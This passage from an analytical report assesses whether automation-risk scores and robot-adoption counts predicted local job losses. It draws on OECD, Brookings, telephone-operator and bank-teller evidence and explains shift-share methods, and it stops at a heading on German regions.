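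They also report that the link with city size would disappear only if the occupation scores had errors of more than 50 percent. This is more reassuring about scattered errors, which tend to cancel out in an average, than about errors that run the same way for a whole class of jobs, such as the low-paid service work that kept growing despite Frey and Osborne's high scores. If small cities have a larger share of that work, as the exponent for service jobs implies, anyone who reads the map as a forecast will expect too many job losses there.

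Muro and colleagues found a similar geographic pattern using different scores, McKinsey's estimates of the share of each occupation's tasks that existing technology could do. The average worker's job was 48 percent automatable in metropolitan areas with fewer than 250,000 people and 50 percent automatable in rural areas. The figure reached about 55 percent in small manufacturing centres such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina, but was much lower in university towns such as Charlottesville and Ithaca and in small state capitals such as Bismarck and Santa Fe. Among the 100 largest metropolitan areas, it ranged from 39 percent in Washington, D.C., to 50 percent in Toledo, Ohio.

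Muro and colleagues expected education to be decisive in how automation affects large cities. The overall pattern supports them, but their table has exceptions. In McAllen, Texas, and Bakersfield, California, fewer than one adult in five has a bachelor's degree, and 23 percent of jobs are in highly automatable occupations. In Portland, Oregon, 39 percent of adults have a degree, but the share of such jobs is slightly higher, at 24 percent.

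For other rich countries, the main estimates come from the OECD's *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2018* (2018). OECD economists applied the occupation scores behind their 14 percent estimate to each region's mix of occupations, which they estimated from its mix of industries. The OECD's *Regional policy is facing disruptive technologies* (2019) reports that the share of jobs at high risk ranged from 4.3 to 39.3 percent across regions. The region around Oslo was near the bottom and West Slovakia near the top. The gap between a country's highest and lowest regions was about 12 percentage points in Spain and 1 point in Canada.

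These are large regions, such as US states and Canadian provinces, and their averages hide local differences. The OECD's *How COVID-19 could accelerate local labour market transitions* (2020) used a wider measure that also counts jobs likely to change significantly. By that measure, the share of jobs affected is between 45 and 47 percent in every Canadian province, but within British Columbia it ranges from 45 percent on Vancouver Island and the nearby coast to 59 percent in the Northeast, a region of mines, forests and gas fields.

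Crowley, Doran and McCann (2021), in *The vulnerability of European regional labour markets to job automation*, made a similar calculation for European regions using the 2018 Labour Force Survey. The least vulnerable regions tended to be densely populated and to have "unrelated variety", a spread of industries with little in common. The regions likely to face more disruption had many clerical workers, craft workers and machine operators.

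### Regional employment, 2011 to 2016

OECD economists also sorted 231 regions in 21 countries by whether they gained or lost jobs between 2011 and 2016, and by whether the change came mostly in occupations at higher or lower risk of automation. The table adds up their country figures, with and without the United States.

| Change in employment, 2011–16 | All regions | Share | Without the US | Share |
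|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gained jobs, mostly in lower-risk occupations | 138 | 60% | 89 | 49% |
| Gained jobs, mostly in higher-risk occupations | 24 | 10% | 23 | 13% |
| Lost jobs, mostly in higher-risk occupations | 48 | 21% | 47 | 26% |
| Lost jobs, mostly in lower-risk occupations | 21 | 9% | 21 | 12% |

The OECD's press release, *Job automation risks vary widely across different regions within countries* (2018), presented the 60 percent figure as encouraging, saying that these regions had created more low-risk jobs than they had lost in high-risk sectors. The table shows only that employment grew in these regions, mostly in lower-risk occupations. It doesn't show that new work was making up for automated work, as the press release's wording suggests. The United States also raises the share considerably, because each state counts as one region and 49 of the 51 (the states and the District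 of Columbia) are in this group. Without the US regions, the share falls to just under half.

A more serious problem is that the sorting groups regions by what happened to them, not by how exposed they were at the start, so it can't show whether the riskiest regions did worse. The country figures are only suggestive. All four Slovak regions gained jobs, three of them mostly in higher-risk occupations. All seven Norwegian regions also gained jobs, mostly in lower-risk ones. So regions near both the top and the bottom of the risk ranking grew, which fits the OECD's separate finding that countries with more high-risk jobs did not grow more slowly.

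More than half of the 69 regions that lost jobs were in Greece (12 of its 13 regions), Spain (12 of 19) and Italy (12 of 21). The OECD notes that the economic downturn had hit southern Europe harder. Yet it also describes losing jobs mainly in higher-risk occupations as typical of a region undergoing structural change caused by automation, and 20 of the 48 regions that fit this description are in Greece and Spain. A deep recession explains the pattern in those 20 regions at least as well, since it also destroys many manual and routine jobs.

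More detailed figures from Ontario link higher automation risk to weak job growth, but the weak growth came before the risk scores. The share of jobs at risk in 2018 ranged from 41 percent in Ottawa to 49 percent in the Stratford–Bruce Peninsula region. According to the OECD, the higher-risk regions had seen modest or negative employment growth over the previous decade. They also had less-educated workforces and smaller shares of working-age people, and they had been losing residents to other places. A forecaster who simply extended the earlier trend would have marked the same regions as likely to struggle.

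The overlap may exist partly because poorly performing regions have automated less so far. The OECD finds that places with low productivity have more jobs that are highly automatable, and suggests that firms there use advanced machines less and so have more left to automate. If so, a high regional score partly reflects low past investment, which can hold back employment whether or not the region later automates.

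### The routine share, 1980 to 2016

The regional index with the longest record is older than all of these forecasts. The economists David Autor and David Dorn built it to study what computers did to local job markets after 1980. They took ratings of each occupation's routine, manual and abstract tasks from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the US Department of Labor's forerunner to O\*NET, and combined them:

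routine intensity = ln(routine rating) − ln(manual rating) − ln(abstract rating)

An occupation with ratings of 6, 1 and 2 gets ln 6 − ln 1 − ln 2, or about 1.1. One with ratings of 2, 2 and 5 gets about −1.6. Autor and Dorn called an occupation routine-intensive if it fell in the top third of 1980 employment on this scale. A commuting zone's routine share is the percentage of its workers in those occupations. It is in effect the usual regional average, with routine-intensive occupations scored 1 and all others 0.

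Muro and colleagues at Brookings extended Autor and Dorn's data, which ended in 2012, to 2016. In 1980 the routine share ranged from 18.1 to 38.9 percent across commuting zones. It was high in manufacturing centres such as Detroit (37.7 percent), Greensboro (37.6 percent) and Providence (37.0 percent). It was also in the high thirties in New York, San Francisco and Washington, because their offices employed many clerks and typists. The share was low in places that specialised in tourism, education and health, or energy, such as Las Vegas, Raleigh and Houston.

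Over the next 36 years, computers became cheap and routine employment declined across the country. A place's routine share predicted one specific outcome, the increase in the share of its workers without a college education who had low-skill service jobs, such as cleaner, security guard, kitchen worker and home health aide. Muro and colleagues found that, among the 140 zones with more than 500,000 residents, those with the highest routine shares in 1980 had the largest increases. In Winston-Salem, Chicago, Pittsburgh, New York, San Francisco and Washington, where routine jobs had been more than 32 percent of the total, the service-job share rose by more than 12 percentage points. In Las Vegas, Raleigh and Modesto, it rose by about 4 points.

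This outcome measures the kind of work people did, not how many people had work. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers without a college education, and 120 of them, or 12 percent, are in low-skill services. If 120 factory workers become cleaners and cooks, the share doubles to 24 percent with no loss of employment. The share also doubles if 500 factory workers leave town or stop working and the town gains no service jobs. The plot can't distinguish between these cases for any one city. Muro and colleagues describe the change as a move into lower-paid work, with continued employment. National totals support this, since the economy added 54 million jobs between 1980 and 2016 and the proportion of people over 16 with a job rose from 55 to 57 percent.

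The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of computers from other pressures on the same places. Zones with high routine shares tended to have a lot of manufacturing, and this link was strongest at the top of the ranking, so cheap imports put pressure on many of the same cities in the same years. Muro and colleagues acknowledge this, but they plot only the 1980 share against the later change, without adjusting for trade or earlier trends.

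The OECD found a comparable result outside the United States. The share of middle-skill jobs (clerical, craft, machine-operating and skilled farm work) had fallen in almost all of its regions since about 2000, and by 10 percentage points or more in over a quarter of them. In Italy, it fell by 13 points in Marche but only 0.2 in Calabria. Regions that started with the most middle-skill jobs tended to see the biggest changes. Crowley, Doran and McCann list largely the same jobs as signs that a region is vulnerable, so this earlier record gives some support to using their ranking to predict where job mixes will change.

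Part of this is arithmetic. If every region lost a third of its middle-skill share, a region that started at 45 percent would lose 15 percentage points and one that started at 30 percent would lose 10, even if the technology affected both equally. The starting share is also a poor guide to what replaces the lost jobs. High-skill work grew more than low-skill work in most regions, but low-skill work grew more in about one in six. Research on France cited by the OECD found that almost all cities lost middle-skill jobs, and that large cities moved towards high-skill work while smaller ones moved towards low-skill work.

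The record of the routine share also gives little support to the 2019 map, because the two rank many places differently. Greensboro and Winston-Salem are near the top of both. But New York, San Francisco and Washington went from among the most routine-intensive places in 1980 to among the least exposed in 2016, while Las Vegas went from low to high. The main reason is the score for low-wage services. McKinsey rated food preparation and serving as 81 percent automatable, the highest of any occupational group, but in the earlier period this kind of work absorbed people who had lost routine jobs. The 2019 map's rating of places like Las Vegas therefore depends on automation affecting restaurants as it earlier affected factories and offices. The growth of food preparation jobs up to 2019 showed no sign of that.

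### Exposure scores and unemployment

Changes in total employment can miss people who lose their jobs. If a bank dismisses 50 tellers and hires 50 advisers, its employment is unchanged, but 50 people may be out of work. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tried to measure this directly. They collected monthly records from 2010 to 2020 of who was receiving unemployment benefits in each US state, by broad group of previous occupation, and calculated:

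unemployment risk = benefit recipients ÷ (benefit recipients + people employed)

If a state has 1,000 former construction workers on benefits and 19,000 people working in construction, the unemployment risk for construction workers is 5 percent. An occupation's share of a state's employment was a poor guide to its unemployment risk, with a correlation of only −0.13. Among computer and mathematical workers in Nebraska, however, the two rose together.

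Frank, Ahn and Moro then tested how much of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months twelve exposure scores could explain. The scores ranged from measures of routine work to a 2024 rating of exposure to language models. To test scores in combination, the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weight on unhelpful variables and can drop them entirely.

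| What the equation includes | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability alone | 0.1% |
| The best single score (Arntz and colleagues) | 10.7% |
| All twelve scores | 29.8% |
| Skills, education, state, year and month, without the scores | 57.4% |
| All of these together | 75.5% |

The individual scores did badly, and they often disagreed about which occupations were exposed. Combining them added 18 points to a model that already accounted for skills, education, place and season. Frank, Ahn and Moro interpret this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but say their design can't establish cause.

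There are good reasons to doubt even the cautious version. The combined model gives exposure to language models a statistically significant negative weight, although almost no employer used them between 2010 and 2020. This means the occupations most exposed to language models had slightly less unemployment than the other variables would imply. The exposure score must reflect some lasting feature of the occupations, such as office work being steadier than building work, and the other scores may do the same. Frey and Osborne's probability also has a negative weight in the full model, which is the opposite of what a forecast of job losses would imply, although the sign of one variable is hard to interpret when the model includes eleven related ones.

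The small number of occupation groups adds to the problem. The US classification has only 22 broad civilian groups, and a dozen scores plus a set of skill measures can come close to identifying each one. The model may therefore explain unemployment risk largely by identifying the occupation, such as construction, where work is seasonal. Frank, Ahn and Moro checked that the improvement held when they predicted observations left out of the fitting, a tenth at a time. If they chose the tenth at random, though, the fitting data still included the same occupations in other states and months. A stricter check would fit the model to data from 2010 to 2015 and predict 2016 to 2020, or leave out whole occupations.

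The scores added less to predictions for places. Frank, Ahn and Moro also calculated exposure for whole states. Any single score added little to explaining a state's unemployment rate or its rate of quits and dismissals, and all of them together improved the explanation by about a sixth. The most useful score varied by place and year. Three scores based on the wording of patents worked best in California, and a measure of computer use was associated with higher unemployment risk up to 2016 but with lower risk by 2020.

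### What a test of the 2018–19 city rankings requires

The OECD's regional employment figures end in 2016, before the maps were published, and the benefit records stop in 2020 and cover whole states. Checking the city rankings requires later, more local data. The best source for job totals is the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, in which BLS counts nearly all payroll jobs by county from employers' unemployment insurance filings. With county counts, a researcher can use the 2018 metropolitan boundaries for every year and then check whether the published exposure figures improve on a forecast based on each city's past growth.

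Even if the occupation scores are good, the expected effect on a city is small. In Coelli and Borland's data for 2013 to 2018, an increase in the Frey and Osborne probability from 0 to 1 was associated with 6.6 points less employment growth. The cities that Frank and colleagues studied range from about 50 to 75 percent exposure. If each occupation in a city simply followed its national trend, the most exposed city would grow only about 1.7 points more slowly over five years than the least exposed one (0.25 × 6.6). For two cities that differ tenfold in population, the average gap would be 0.2 points. American cities' growth rates often differ by 10 points or more over five years, for reasons such as migration, housing costs and the price of oil. The rankings would therefore be visibly linked to employment only if the effects on occupations were much larger than the record shows, or if losses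 spread from exposed jobs to the rest of the local economy.

The pandemic makes the forecasts even harder to test. Accommodation and food services had the highest automation potential of any industry in the scores that Muro and colleagues used, at 73 percent, and was also among the industries that lockdowns hit hardest. Las Vegas and other tourist cities lost many jobs in 2020, and a simple comparison would treat those losses as evidence that the map was right. The OECD found that regions with low automation risk did not always have low pandemic risk, so a researcher could compare places where the two differ. But controlling for the pandemic may also remove some real automation. The OECD cites a study of the 2008 recession, which found that firms in the hardest-hit US cities tended to replace routine workers with technology and more highly skilled staff.

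A place can lose jobs because its workers retire or move away, and the labour force shrank in almost 30 percent of OECD regions over the decade before 2020. The test should therefore use the share of working-age residents with a job as well as the number of jobs, although that share can stay high if people who lose work move away. Remote work, which let some well-paid workers leave big cities after 2020, could also raise employment in small places exposed to automation, independently of automation itself.

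The forecasts behind these maps predate generative AI, and different jobs are exposed to it, so the best period for judging the forecasts is 2019 to late 2022. But the pandemic and the recovery take up almost all of those years.

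## What did the forecasts leave out?

Reading an exposure score as a forecast of job losses leaves out at least six things. Three of them make the forecast too high: the time and money firms need to adopt a machine, the extra sales that lower prices can bring, and the appearance of new kinds of work. Forecasters in the 2010s also misjudged which skills would be hard to automate, so their forecasts were too low for writers and other creative workers. The last two omissions, differences between people with the same job title and other shocks to the economy, mostly make a forecast less precise and can push it either way.

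### The gap between invention and use

Muro and colleagues present their forecast as covering 2016 to 2030 and put 36 million American jobs in the highly exposed group. They took their scores from McKinsey, whose analysts did not expect the technology to reach its full potential before 2040, or for firms to finish adopting it before 2065. On that timetable, very few of the 36 million jobs would be gone by 2030.

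Cost explains part of the delay, and its effect depends on local wages. Suppose an activity pays 20 percent less in a small town than in a big city, and the technology to automate it initially costs more than either wage. If prices fell each year at the rates McKinsey assumed, software would become cheaper than the worker about four years later in the small town than in the city, and hardware a little over one year later. Frey and Osborne's scores tend to be higher for low-paid work and in small cities, so places with the highest scores often have the least reason to automate early.

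The forecasts also left out the cost of data. The Oxford panel labelled taxi driving fully automatable, assuming that plenty of data on roads, weather and drivers would be available. But someone has to gather and store the data and give others access to them, a step Wolters calls a "data bottleneck".

Telephone switching is one of the best-documented cases of delayed automation. Early operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. Inventors had a mechanical replacement in the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the US network, began to adopt it only in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2022), in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, trace the delay to the company's own organisation. Operators had once made up more than half of its workforce, and nearly every other part of the business had developed around the switchboard, so AT&T first had to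 adapt the firm and the machine to each other. Even then, they found, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. Manual switching became harder as a network grew, because each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one.

Similar towns therefore switched to dial service at very different times. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dates the first switch in nearly 3,000 American cities, only 332 of which had switched by 1940. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. A national score for telephone operators would have been the same in both towns throughout those 14 years.

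Regulators can slow adoption or help pay for it. For example, AT&T cited its spending on the new equipment when it asked local regulators to approve higher telephone rates.

Forecasts that ignore how long adoption takes overstate the jobs lost by a given date, but past adoption times are an unreliable way to correct them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported in September 2025 that almost 40 percent of Americans were using generative AI, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Trying a chatbot does not necessarily change how a person's firm works, but a forecaster who relied on the history of dishwashers and airbags, as McKinsey did, would have expected much slower early adoption.

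### Cloth and bank tellers

A score on its own also takes no account of how much customers buy. If the price of a product falls in proportion to the labour it needs, the effect on jobs is:

employment after ÷ employment before = A^(e − 1)

If output per worker rises by a factor of A and prices fall in proportion, employment changes by a factor of A^(e−1). Here e is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If output per worker doubles, employment rises by 41 percent with an elasticity of 1.5 and falls by 29 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. Treating exposure as job loss assumes an elasticity of zero, which gives a fall of 50 percent. If customers buy more as prices fall, the true loss is smaller.

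*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. Manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more before higher productivity began to reduce them. Bessen argues that this happened because demand became less elastic. When cloth was expensive, people owned few clothes and bought much more as the price fell. Once most people had all the clothes they wanted, further price cuts added little to sales, so productivity gains reduced the number of workers. All three industries still spent more decades gaining jobs than losing them, as Bessen notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*.

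The weavers themselves often did badly. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how power looms displaced several hundred thousand skilled and well-paid handloom weavers within a few decades of the early Industrial Revolution. Fewer power-loom workers replaced them, for less pay and in dangerous conditions, and the real wages of the remaining handloom weavers fell steeply. A forecast of disaster would have been about right for a town of handloom weavers. These losses are compatible with Bessen's account because he counts an industry's jobs over generations and does not follow the people who held the old ones.

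Bank tellers are the usual modern example. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and had about 400,000 of them by 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Bessen argues that the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. The two changes nearly cancel out, since 0.67 × 1.4 is about 0.94.

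Teller employment has fallen a long way since 2010, where accounts of it often end. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a job profile updated in August 2026, there were 339,200 tellers in 2025. The agency projects 294,500 by 2035, a fall of 13 percent, while it expects total employment to grow by 3 percent. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 percent, and the drop in job postings at almost two-thirds. Measured from about 550,000 tellers in 2010 to the Bureau's 2025 figure, the decline is about 38 percent, so its exact size is uncertain.

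Online banking reduced the need for bank branches, which cash machines had made cheaper to run. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customers who deposit cheques by phone to visit branches less often, and expects the remaining branches to employ fewer tellers because of video kiosks and more capable cash machines. A 1980 forecast that machines would replace tellers would have been wrong for about 30 years before it proved correct.

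Cash machines may also get too much credit for the growth. The Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, attributes the long expansion of branches to deregulation, which led to a wave of mergers and acquisitions in the 1980s and 1990s. Some of the new branches would probably have opened without cash machines, so the teller case is weaker evidence for the demand effect than it usually appears.

The Richmond Fed also finds that areas with more financially sophisticated households are losing bank branches faster. If those areas also have more graduates, as seems likely, tellers are losing their jobs first in places that the maps of the 2010s showed as relatively safe.

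### Work that nobody had listed

Researchers score the tasks in a database of existing jobs, so their scores leave out work that doesn't exist yet. Muro and colleagues cite an estimate that occupations with new job titles accounted for half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007. Elsewhere in the study they make the stronger claim that these occupations "didn't exist previously", but many new titles are specialised versions of old jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of the medical stenographer. Stenographers and note-taking already existed, but doctors had not employed people to take notes for them.

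Leaving out new kinds of jobs makes forecasts of national job losses too high. It doesn't affect the forecast for a particular occupation, since a new kind of job elsewhere doesn't bring back a bank teller's position. Its effect on the forecast for a particular region is unknown. Muro and colleagues say they can't show how many new jobs will emerge or where, and a town that loses its old jobs may not get the new ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of no academic study that tried to predict new occupations systematically.

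### One score for different kinds of work

Arntz and colleagues got a much lower estimate than Frey and Osborne largely because they allowed for differences in the tasks that people with the same job title do. Telephone operators are a historical example. Some worked in telephone companies' exchanges, while others with the same title did similar work on private switchboards for employers in other industries. When a city switched to dial service, the number of young women working as operators in its telephone exchanges fell by 50 to 80 percent, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no effect on the number working as operators in other industries. An average automation risk score for all telephone operators would have been too low for the first group and too high for the second.

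The direction of the error depends on how a researcher uses the score. Suppose an occupation scores 0.75, but half of its workers should be at 0.95 and half at 0.55. With the usual cut-off of 0.7, all of them count as high risk when only half should. If the occupation's score falls just below the cut-off, none of its workers count as high risk even though some should, as may have happened in Arntz and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent. Coelli and Borland think Frey and Osborne overestimated the risk, because the panel gave some occupations a 1 even though they include tasks that are hard to automate.

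Errors in an occupation's national score largely cancel out in a regional ranking if each place has a similar mix of workers within that occupation. But if bookkeepers in big cities, for example, spend more time advising clients than bookkeepers elsewhere, the national score makes big cities look more exposed to automation than they are.

### The wrong list of safe skills

Most forecasters of the 2010s expected creative and professional work to be hard to automate. Muro and colleagues listed "creative" professional and technical roles among the more secure jobs. On average, they rated 24 percent of tasks in occupations requiring a bachelor's degree as automatable, compared with 55 percent in other occupations. But they added that AI might begin to put pressure on higher-paid work.

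The reasoning behind this was plausible. Frey and Osborne asked their panel whether a job's tasks could be "sufficiently specified" for a computer, and they regarded creativity as hard to specify in code. Language models and image generators made that question much less relevant because they learned from enormous numbers of examples instead of written rules. There were early signs of this in fashion. Wolters points out that the panel had labelled fashion designers as not automatable, but by 2017 Amazon had software that could recognise a style and generate new clothes in it.

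Evidence of falling demand came first from freelance work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online labour platforms fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. Demand for AI-related tasks rose on the same platforms. Freelance markets probably exaggerate the effect on overall employment, because clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, while cutting staff jobs involves notice, severance pay and internal argument. Even so, writing had been near the top of the list of supposedly safe work. The evidence on social skills is thinner, since demand for translation is a poor guide to demand for negotiation or care.

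Correcting the forecasts takes more than scaling all the scores down, because they were too high for some jobs and too low for others. Coelli and Borland suspected that machine-learning experts overrate their own technology, and cited evidence that surgeons overrate the treatments they provide. That would fit the panel's view of accountants in 2013, but the panel underrated the technology for fashion designers. Because workers in the two groups of jobs tend to live in different places, correcting both errors can reverse a ranking of regions.

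### Shocks that hide an effect or imitate one

Other events in the same years affect the employment record that researchers use to judge a score, though not what the score measures. Bank deregulation helped hide the effect of cash machines on jobs for decades, because new branches created jobs while the machines removed them. Import competition and migration can also obscure the effect of automation on local employment.

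*The Decline of Bank Branching*, a study of openings and closings from 2001 to 2023, concludes that the pandemic sped up closures by making customers rely more on digital services. The technology existed before 2020, but lockdowns led more people to use it. Neither the technology nor the pandemic explains all the lost teller jobs, and a comparison of 2019 with 2023 measures their combined effect. *Automated Teller Machine*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, cites a 15 percent fall in teller jobs between 2022 and 2023 alone, which is more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects over the next ten years. Technology that spreads gradually seldom causes such a large fall in one year, so something else, possibly a change in the survey, probably contributed.

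Interest rates can cause bank branch closures that look like an effect of technology. A bank profits from the gap between market interest rates and what it pays its depositors. Where customers move their money as soon as rates rise, that gap is small and a branch is worth less to the bank. *The Decline of Bank Branching* identifies this as the main reason for closures. Households that respond quickly to rates also use digital banking most, so a map of branch closures will look like a map of digital banking even where customers' response to interest rates caused many of the closures.

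### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

The mechanisation of telephone exchanges shows what happens to a place when machines take over an occupation. Few occupations employed more American women in 1920 than telephone operating, and nearly all operators were young, white and born in the United States. The share of women's jobs exposed to the new switches was similar to the share of today's American workforce employed as cashiers or in customer service. Feigenbaum and Gross focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, where the telephone company usually switched everyone to dial service at once. They compared the 261 cities that switched by 1940 with the rest, before and after the change.

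To find out what happened to the operators themselves, the researchers had to follow individual women from one census to the next. Many women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to link their records. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

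Ten years later, women who had been operators in a city that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Those still working were about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5 percent lower. Few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry. An official survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. After a year, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs in other industries, and the other 27 had neither. Many of those who found work had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

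Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as telephone operators fell by 0.66 points after a city switched. If a forecaster had given the occupation a perfect score and assumed that the women who would have taken those jobs would find no other work, the forecast would have been an equal fall in the group's employment rate. The estimated change was a rise of 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.43. A fall of 0.66 is only about 1.6 standard errors from that estimate, so the data do not firmly exclude it.

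Working women in this age group moved mainly into restaurant work, which rose by about 0.8 percentage points as a share of their employment, and secretarial work, which rose by about 0.5. If the women had spread across existing jobs in proportion to each job's size, the gains would have been less than 0.1 and 0.2 points. Younger women more often went into restaurant work, which paid less than the telephone exchange, and older women into secretarial work, which paid about the same. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, but their data can't rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

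New work explains more of the recovery in young women's employment than cheaper telephone service does. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before. Telephone rates usually went up when a city switched to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. The recovery also depended on the local economy. Young women's employment fell after the switch in the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest. Cities with a lot of manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also seem to have created fewer new jobs for young women.

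Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that the operators were a small share of total employment compared with the jobs that software, robots or AI might affect. The operators' successors could also move into office work because the new switches did not automate typing. A technology that automated both switchboards and typing in the same decade would have removed one of their two main alternatives.

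## Did measured adoption of robots and AI predict local job losses better?

Researchers have linked local employment more clearly to counts of installed robots than to automation risk scores, at least in the United States. Between 1990 and 2007, employment did worse in American places whose industries bought many robots than in similar places where they bought few. In German regions with many robots, factory jobs fell and service jobs rose by about as much. A study of AI in the United States up to about 2020 also found weaker employment where adoption was higher, but it relied on a rough measure of adoption, the number of computing jobs. Researchers made all of these estimates afterward, using adoption figures that nobody had at the start.

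### Counting robots instead of rating jobs

A count of installed robots, unlike a risk score, reflects machines that worked well enough for firms to buy them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used such counts in *Robots and Jobs* to estimate how robots affected employment. They criticise forecasts like Frey and Osborne's for ignoring how other industries and occupations respond when machines take over some of the work.

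Their counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, which surveys robot suppliers every year. It counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it runs automatically and its users can reprogram it for several tasks. A welding arm on a car line qualifies, but a loom or a lift does not. This definition is much narrower than what a risk score covers, which includes software and every other kind of machine.

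The federation counts robots by country and industry, but not by town. It has no industry figures for the United States before 2004, and about 30 percent of the robots in its data are not classified by industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo assigned those robots to industries in the same proportions as the classified ones.

### How the shift-share measure works

To get from industries to towns, economists use a shift-share measure, which combines national changes in each industry with each place's earlier mix of industries:

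regional exposure to robots = sum over industries of (industry's earlier share of local jobs × national growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

Acemoglu and Restrepo first correct robot growth for growth in output, because an expanding industry buys more robots even if it automates nothing new. Suppose carmakers go from 10 to 34 robots per thousand workers, counting both against the starting workforce, while their output grows by 40 percent. Expansion alone would have added 4 robots, so the corrected growth is 34 − 10 − 4 = 20. The correction made little difference for 1993 to 2007, because most industries had few robots at the start.

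The next table applies the formula to two invented towns. The last column of growth figures, for other countries, comes into play below.

| Industry | Town C, share of jobs | Town D, share of jobs | Robot growth, US | Robot growth, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 20% | 2% | 20 | 25 |
| Food | 10% | 10% | 2 | 3 |
| Services | 70% | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure, US figures** | 4.2 | 0.6 | | |
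| **Exposure, other countries' figures** | 5.3 | 0.8 | | |

On the US figures, town C's exposure is 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2 robots per thousand workers, and town D's is 0.6. Nobody has counted the robots in either town, so the calculation assumes that a car plant in town C has as many robots per worker as the average American car plant, much as a risk score assumes that an occupation is equally exposed everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo found some indirect support for this assumption, since commuting zones with higher exposure had more of the specialist firms that install and program robots.

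If the share of residents with a job then falls by 1.8 percentage points more in town C than in town D, the estimated effect is a drop of 0.5 points (1.8 ÷ 3.6) for each extra robot per thousand workers. With real data, researchers fit a line through hundreds of places and adjust for differences such as age and education.

This estimate is misleading if something else affected both robot adoption and employment. For example, American carmakers might have bought robots because unions won higher wages, and those wages might have reduced hiring even without the robots. Researchers therefore use robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, a variable that predicts American adoption but should not affect American jobs in any other way.

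The towns' exposure differs by 4.5 on the foreign figures and by 3.6 on the American ones, so each extra foreign robot is associated with 0.8 of an American one. Each extra foreign robot is also associated with a 0.4-point fall in the employment rate (1.8 ÷ 4.5). Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives a fall of 0.5 points per American robot. This matches the simple estimate only because there are two towns. With hundreds of places, the two estimates usually differ because the instrument leaves out American adoption that foreign adoption does not predict.

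Acemoglu and Restrepo took their foreign figures from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. They excluded Germany because it was so far ahead that it might be a poor guide to American industry. Their instrument used each zone's industry mix in 1970, which robots could not yet have changed.

### American commuting zones, 1990 to 2007

The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that an increase of that size lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in private employment by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. That is about six fewer jobs per robot, including jobs in local shops and services that lost customers.

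Their national estimate is about half as large as their local one. One more robot per thousand workers reduces the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent. The national figure is smaller because people elsewhere in the country benefit from cheaper goods. It depends on a model of trade between zones, whereas the local figure comes from comparing zones directly. MIT's Sloan business school puts the national loss at about 400,000 jobs.

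Most of the country had little exposure. In many areas the increase was 0.27 to 0.67 robots per thousand workers, but in parts of the industrial Midwest and Texas it was between 5 and 10. Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, had about one more robot per thousand workers than Omaha, at the 25th. Using the European robot figures directly, Acemoglu and Restrepo found a fall of 0.45 points per extra robot per thousand workers, so the expected gap between the two cities is less than half a point over the whole period. Between Detroit and West Palm Beach, which differ by about nine robots per thousand workers, it is about 4 points. The measure therefore separates a few car-making areas sharply from the rest of the country, but it does little to rank ordinary cities.

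The job losses were largest in manufacturing and in routine manual, assembly and similar work. Construction, retail and personal services lost jobs too. About three-quarters of the additional people without work left the labour force, so a forecaster who checked only the unemployment rate would have missed most of the effect. Claims for retirement and disability benefits rose. Some people may also have moved away, but the evidence for this is imprecise.

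The robot measure gives very little weight to restaurants and shops, because they have hardly any industrial robots. Frey and Osborne and McKinsey rated much of that work as highly automatable, but it kept growing. This is probably one reason the robot measure did better. The other is that it uses adoption figures from the same years as the job losses, which no forecast has.

### German regions, 1994 to 2014

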